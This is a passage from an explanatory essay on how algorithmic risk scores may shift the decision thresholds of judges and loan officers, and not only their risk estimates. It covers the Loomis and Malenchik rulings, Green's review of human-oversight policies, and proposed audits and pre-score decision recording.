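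The court rejected Malenchik's argument that the judge should not have considered the score. It held that scores are neither aggravating nor mitigating circumstances and should not determine the length of a sentence, but that judges may use them to "supplement and enhance" their weighing of other evidence. The court left it to trial judges to give the tools "appropriate weight".

An oversight rule that treats the score as one more piece of evidence stops a judge from adding a year to a sentence because the score is high. But a score might also lead her to take every sign of danger more seriously. She would then add the year because of the defendant's criminal record, which the law allows, without having to mention the score.

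The Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) set stricter conditions. Prosecutors believed Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment tool, rated him high-risk on all three of its scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment, and sentenced him to a total of six years in prison and five under supervision.

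The Supreme Court upheld the sentence but limited how judges may use COMPAS. They may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and a score may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely in the community. Judges must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Every report that contains a COMPAS score must warn the judge that:

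- the company keeps its method secret
- scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals
- some studies have asked whether the tool rates too many minority offenders as high-risk
- nobody has yet checked the tool on Wisconsin's population
- its makers designed it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing

The first four warnings concern how much a judge should trust the score as an estimate. The fifth, that the tool serves a different purpose, comes closer to the problem but doesn't warn her that reading the score may change how much she cares about risk.

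The court recognised that sentencing has aims unrelated to predicting crime, and called risk scores "a poor fit" for setting the length of a sentence. It expected the warnings to help judges decide how much weight to give the score. But a judge can give the score little weight when she estimates the risk and still give risk more weight in the sentence than she used to.

The trial judge later said that the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without the score, and the Supreme Court concluded that he had given the score little or no weight. He may have been right, but people tend to underestimate how much advice influenced them when asked what they would have decided without it, so his answer is weak evidence. Requiring independent reasons doesn't help much, because the same long criminal record can support one sentence under a lenient criterion and a longer sentence under a strict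 criterion.

Justice Abrahamson agreed with the ruling in *State v. Eric L. Loomis* but wrote separately that judges must explain their reasoning about risk-assessment tools on the record. This would expose a judge who misunderstood the tool, but not one who hadn't noticed that her criterion had changed, because she could only write down the reasons she knew about.

New Jersey's courts took a similar position in a 2017 report to the governor and legislature on the pretrial reform that introduced the PSA, writing that the tool does not replace judges' discretion. Green and Chen list this report and both rulings among the sources that rely on the assumption that scores improve predictions without altering how people weigh risk. The assumption isn't worded that way in the rulings, but they depend on it. If a score can change how a judge weighs risk, leaving the weighing to the judge doesn't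 protect the defendant from the score's influence.

### Forty-one policies on human oversight

Ben Green, who co-wrote the 2021 experiment, examined such rules more widely. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals that call for a human role when governments use algorithms. He sorted them into three approaches:

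| What the policy asks for | Documents | Example | How an official with a changed criterion complies |
|---|---|---|---|
| No significant decisions made "solely" by machine | 20 | The EU's data protection law, the GDPR | She makes the decision herself |
| Human discretion | 14 | Canada's directive that a human make the final decision in high-impact federal cases | She is free to disregard the score |
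| "Meaningful" human involvement | 7 | Washington State's law on facial recognition | She understands the tool, considers everything and can overrule it |

The collection shows that lawmakers in many countries rely on the same idea, but it isn't a representative sample. Green searched for recent and prominent policies, and ten of the documents concern American criminal justice tools or the child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County.

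The "meaningful" policies are the most demanding. Green finds that none of them defines "meaningful" precisely, but together they call for officials who can disagree with the tool, understand how it works and avoid relying on it too much. The European Commission took this approach in its 2021 proposal for the AI Act. Article 14 of the Act, now law, requires that people overseeing high-risk systems can stay alert to automation bias and can disregard or reverse an output. The *National Law Review* reported in July 2026 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*) that an amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

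European data protection regulators ask reviewers to weigh the tool's output alongside all other relevant considerations. A loan officer could do this carefully for every file and still reject twice as many applicants at a given risk as she did before using the tool, because the guidance covers whether she considered the purposes of public lending, not how much weight she gave them.

Green mainly concludes that people can't provide the oversight these policies require. He cites evidence that people often override algorithms in the wrong cases, that explanations can increase trust in bad advice, and that automation bias persists after training. Most of this evidence concerns errors in estimating risk. He also writes that decision-makers, "without realizing it", focus more on the criteria that algorithms highlight, and cites the 2021 experiment. This claim is stronger than the experiment can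 support, because there are doubts about the pretrial result and the survey evidence on awareness is indirect.

### What each safeguard measures

To validate a tool, researchers compare its predictions with what later happened to released defendants or approved borrowers. Officials take no part in this test, so even a perfect result gives no information about an official's threshold. The Wisconsin court would let the state drop the warning that a local validation study is missing once someone completes one. That would reassure judges about the score without showing whether it changes their thresholds.

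Testing whether officials estimate risk better with the tool is an improvement, but the loan participants in the 2021 experiment would have passed that test easily. Comparing decisions with outcomes can even make a change of criterion look like better judgment. In the pretrial simulation, the new criterion alone raised the share of decisions that matched the outcome by 2.7 percentage points. An agency that tracked only this figure would report a success, although no legislator had approved the new balance between risk and liberty.

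Audits for bias usually compare a tool's errors between groups. But a tool with equal errors in every group could still make judges give more weight to risk, which would widen the gap in detention rates between groups whose average risks differ. Checking whether judges treat Black and white defendants with the same score alike would also miss this change if judges gave risk the same extra weight for everyone. If a tool made a lender stricter with all applicants, an auditor might find no difference between groups.

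The right to override protects people from officials who follow a tool blindly, and agencies often cite overrides as proof that this protection works. Under some guidance, regulators should treat decisions as automated if officials agree with an algorithm too often. A judge whose criterion has changed can look independent by this measure. Suppose a court's guidelines recommend release for anyone with a score below 40%. The judge in the opening example puts a defendant's risk at 35%, but her threshold for detention has fallen to 30%, so she detains him. The court records an override and counts it as evidence of her independent judgment.

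Warnings about automation bias try to reduce the weight an official gives the score when she estimates risk. If a warning makes the same judge give the score a weight of one-half instead of two-thirds, her estimate rises from 35% to 37.5%. The warning doesn't change her threshold for detention, and if that has fallen to 30%, she detains the defendant either way.

*Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations* (Engel and Grgić-Hlača, 2021) tested Wisconsin's warnings on laypeople with jury experience. The warnings changed participants' estimates of the chance of reoffending and their confidence, but not their decisions about bail. This is discouraging for courts that want warnings to protect defendants. It is also further evidence that estimates can change without decisions changing. It doesn't show that the warnings changed anyone's criterion, because small changes in estimates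 move few people across a fixed threshold.

Logs of disagreements leave out the one fact that would separate the two effects. Suppose two judges see the same defendant with a score of 30%, and both detain him:

| | Perceived risk | Threshold | Log entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge who distrusts the score | 45% | 40% | Score 30%, detained |
| Judge whose threshold has fallen | 35% | 30% | Score 30%, detained |

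A supervisor can't tell these judges apart by reading the log. Asking for a written reason might help with the first, who could explain why she thinks the score is too low, but the second would probably point to the defendant's earlier missed court date. Some agencies also require a supervisor's approval for an override. This makes disagreement more burdensome, and in McLaughlin and Spiess's model that burden shifts the official's threshold towards the tool's advice, so the safeguard can cause a criterion effect.

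### A change of policy without a vote

How officials balance risk against other aims is part of public policy, even when no statute sets numerical weights for them. Green draws on the political scientist Michael Lipsky, who studied "street-level bureaucrats" such as judges, police officers and social workers. They have to apply the same rules to everyone and also respond to each person's circumstances, and how they balance the two determines what a law does in practice. If a tool makes all of them stricter, it changes the law in practice for the people they deal with.

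Green and Chen object that this change would happen without debate. In pretrial cases, they add, it would extend preventive detention (jailing people for crimes they might commit), a practice whose constitutionality is already contested. A court system could cause this just by buying a tool it believed would only improve predictions.

One objection is that nobody voted on the old criteria either, and in the 2021 experiment these differed widely from person to person. A loan participant one standard deviation stricter than average had about 3.3 times the average participant's odds of rejecting the same applicant. At a perceived risk of 30%, seeing a score multiplied the odds of rejection by about 2.4, so having a reviewer that strict raised the odds more than the score did. If scores also made officials more alike, which the experiment didn't test, outcomes would depend less on who reviewed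 the case, and many people would consider that fairer.

Officials also change their criteria for many reasons that no legislature approves, such as a notorious crime in the news, a new supervisor or a training course. It would be odd to require legislative approval for changes caused by a risk tool but not for those caused by news coverage.

The reply weakens the objection but doesn't defeat it. Across a large programme, strict reviewers partly offset lenient ones, but a shift that affects all of them doesn't cancel out. In the loan simulation, such a shift raised the rejection rate by 8.3 percentage points, or 830 more families rejected per 10,000 applications. The government also chooses to buy the tool, whereas it doesn't choose what crime is in the news. It tells the public that officials will go on weighing cases as before, so it can reasonably be asked to check that they do.

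The democratic objection therefore supports finding out about the change and letting an accountable body decide whether to keep it.

### Testing before adoption

Green proposes "institutional oversight." Before using an algorithm for important decisions, an agency must justify the choice in writing and show evidence that the planned human role works. The public then reviews the justification, and the agency may go ahead only if it gains approval.

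Green's requirement that agencies prove an algorithm improves people's decisions would catch a criterion effect only if the agency had to produce the right evidence. Whether a stricter loan decision is an improvement depends on how much a default matters, so the agency should publish its officials' decision curves with and without the score. Legislators could then discuss whether a 30% default risk should mean a 9% or a 19% chance of rejection without needing to understand log-odds.

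To draw those curves, an agency could repeat the design of the 2021 experiment, in which some people made decisions and others estimated the risk in the same cases. Green and Chen suggest starting with laypeople, then testing experts on written cases, and finally studying officials at work. Testing laypeople is cheap, since the 2,140 people in their analysis earned at most about $7,000 in total.

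Judges are harder to recruit than laypeople, but a large state could probably find the hundred or so that a trial would need. In the pretrial setting, the estimated change in slope among about 780 deciders was 0.27, with a standard error of 0.03. With a tenth as many deciders, the standard error would be about 0.09, which would still give a good chance of detecting a change that large. Another 25 or so judges would have to estimate risk, and everyone would need to see the same few dozen cases so that each case received enough estimates. This sample size assumes that judges respond as strongly as laypeople, and a null result from so small a trial couldn't rule out a weaker effect.

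In a trial of this kind, as in the original, greater agreement or a better understanding of the percentage scale could look like a change in values, so the trial would need checks for both.

A strict rule of this kind also has drawbacks. Unaided decisions never had to pass such a test, and an agency that can't afford a trial might keep a worse system for years.

### Comparing equal risks after adoption

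A tool may also gradually change how officials make decisions as they get used to it, and an afternoon-long trial would miss this. Agencies therefore need a way to monitor decisions once the tool is in use.

The simplest way to look for a change is to calculate scores for old cases and check whether officials now detain or reject more people with the same score. This is a poor test on its own because when officials' risk estimates move closer to the score, detention and rejection rates rise more steeply with the score, even if officials' standards for detaining or rejecting people haven't changed.

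To compare people who looked equally risky, an agency could give a random sample of files to a panel of officials who don't decide the cases. For files from before the agency introduced scores, the panel would estimate risk without one. For later files, it would see the same score as the deciding official. Auditors could then compare detention rates before and after at the same estimated risk.

The samples needed are small enough to collect. If the tool doubled the rejection rate at a perceived risk of 30%, as in the loan experiment, comparing fewer than 200 applicants at that level from each period would probably reveal it. The pretrial difference is smaller, so detecting it would take several times as many defendants, too many for a single judge's cases but not for a city's courts.

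The before-and-after studies of the Allegheny hotline and of immigration detention didn't include such a panel, so the method remains a proposal. Its results, unlike an experiment's, could also be skewed by things officials see that never reach the file, such as a defendant's manner in court, or by crime rates, laws or staff that may change at the same time as the tool. Introducing the tool earlier in some courts than in others, chosen at random, would help separate its effect from those other changes.

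### Setting the threshold in public

A legislature or court could also set the threshold itself instead of leaving each official to choose one. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that this involves many choices, including whether a 35% risk of reoffending should count as high and whether violent crimes need a lower threshold.

Stating a threshold would force lawmakers to be explicit about the harms they are comparing. Using the formula that counts only mistakes, with J for a needless detention and H for a bad release, each threshold implies a ratio:

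| Threshold for detention | Harm of a bad release compared with a needless detention |
|---|---|
| 50% | Equal |
| 40% | 1.5 times as great |
| 30% | About 2.3 times as great |
| 20% | 4 times as great |

A legislator who proposed detaining people at 20% risk would have to argue that jailing four people who would have caused no trouble is no worse than releasing one who does. Defence lawyers could challenge that ratio, which they can't do when a judge applies one without stating it.

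Courts with a release matrix and lenders that use TOTAL already work with published categories or cut-offs. Their experience shows that agencies can publish such standards, but not that doing so keeps officials' criteria stable. A published threshold also turns a score into a recommendation, which officials feel pressure to follow. American immigration officers largely went along when their agency stopped its tool from recommending release. If officials must follow the threshold strictly, they also lose the freedom to release a defendant who would otherwise lose his job or his children. A looser rule would let officials depart from the threshold for stated reasons, and auditors would at least know what they were departing from.

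### Showing the costs of saying no

If a score changes people's criteria by drawing their attention to one risk, an agency could show the competing risk as well. A judge who sees that a defendant has a 30% risk of missing court might also see how often detained defendants lose their jobs.

Support for this idea is indirect, since the 2021 experiment showed only the risk beside each case and had no version that also showed the harms of a strict decision. The display might also make officials more lenient than the law intends, because the agency would choose which harms to mention and how vividly to describe them. The display would need the same kind of trial as the score.

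The harms of detention are also harder to measure reliably. A court can count the hearings missed by people it releases, but measuring how jail affected a defendant requires estimating how he would have fared at home.

### Leaving some cases without advice

McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that if a judge has more to lose by overruling advice to detain, the designer should have the tool recommend detention less often and offer no advice in cases where its predictions are least certain.

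One of their examples shows where the benefit comes from. The judge and the tool each know one number about a defendant, which can fall anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal probability. The defendant causes trouble if the two numbers add up to at least 1. Suppose a needless detention does a harm of 40 and a bad release a harm of 60, and a judge who fears going against advice feels these mistakes twice as strongly when she makes them against the tool. The figures below are not from their paper, but they follow from its model, and give the average harm to the public per 100 defendants:

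| | Judge who uses advice only as evidence | Judge who also fears going against it |
|---|---|---|
| No tool | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Advice in every case, to detain if the tool's number is above 0.5 | 600 | About 665 |
| No advice when the tool's number is in the middle third | 400 | About 429 |

Giving no advice helps the fearful judge a little more than the judge who isn't fearful, cutting the harm by 236 instead of 200. Most of the gain therefore comes from something other than fear. A judge who gets no advice learns that the tool's number is in the middle, so silence works as a third piece of advice. If the tool already shows a percentage, she has this information anyway, and withholding advice would then have a drawback.

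McLaughlin and Spiess don't test the idea on people, and it assumes that the pressure disappears when no advice is given. If scores make an official more alert to danger in general, she will also be more alert in cases without a score, and withholding advice will help less than the model predicts.

### Deciding before seeing the score

Asking people for their own judgement before they see the score has some experimental support. Green and Chen tested several ways of presenting a score in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019). People who made their own prediction first were modestly more accurate and fairer once they saw the score, while explanations and feedback on their performance didn't help. But the task was only to predict risk, so the study didn't test whether a first judgement also keeps the score from changing what people weigh in a decision.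 In their 2021 paper, Green and Chen still list it as an open question whether any change in presentation would do that.

Having officials decide before they see the risk score might make its influence easier to catch. An official who has already decided to approve a loan would have to reverse herself to reject it, and she would notice doing so. The child-welfare teams in Douglas County worked this way and seldom changed their minds. But they also dismissed reassuring scores, so a procedure that makes people stick to their first view can block the tool's benefits as well as its harms.

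Agencies should ask decision-makers to record a decision before they see the risk score. Asking for a risk estimate instead could itself draw their attention to risk. Comparing the first decision with the final one would show how the score changed the decision, but not whether it changed the person's estimate of risk or their criterion for deciding.

The decisions officials make before seeing the score could also reveal a slower change. If an office's officials reject more and more applicants at that stage, although the applications are no worse, the current applicants' scores can't be the reason. The officials may have become more cautious from reading scores in earlier files. They may also have learned from those scores how often borrowers default, though for most laypeople that would be a reason to reject fewer applicants.
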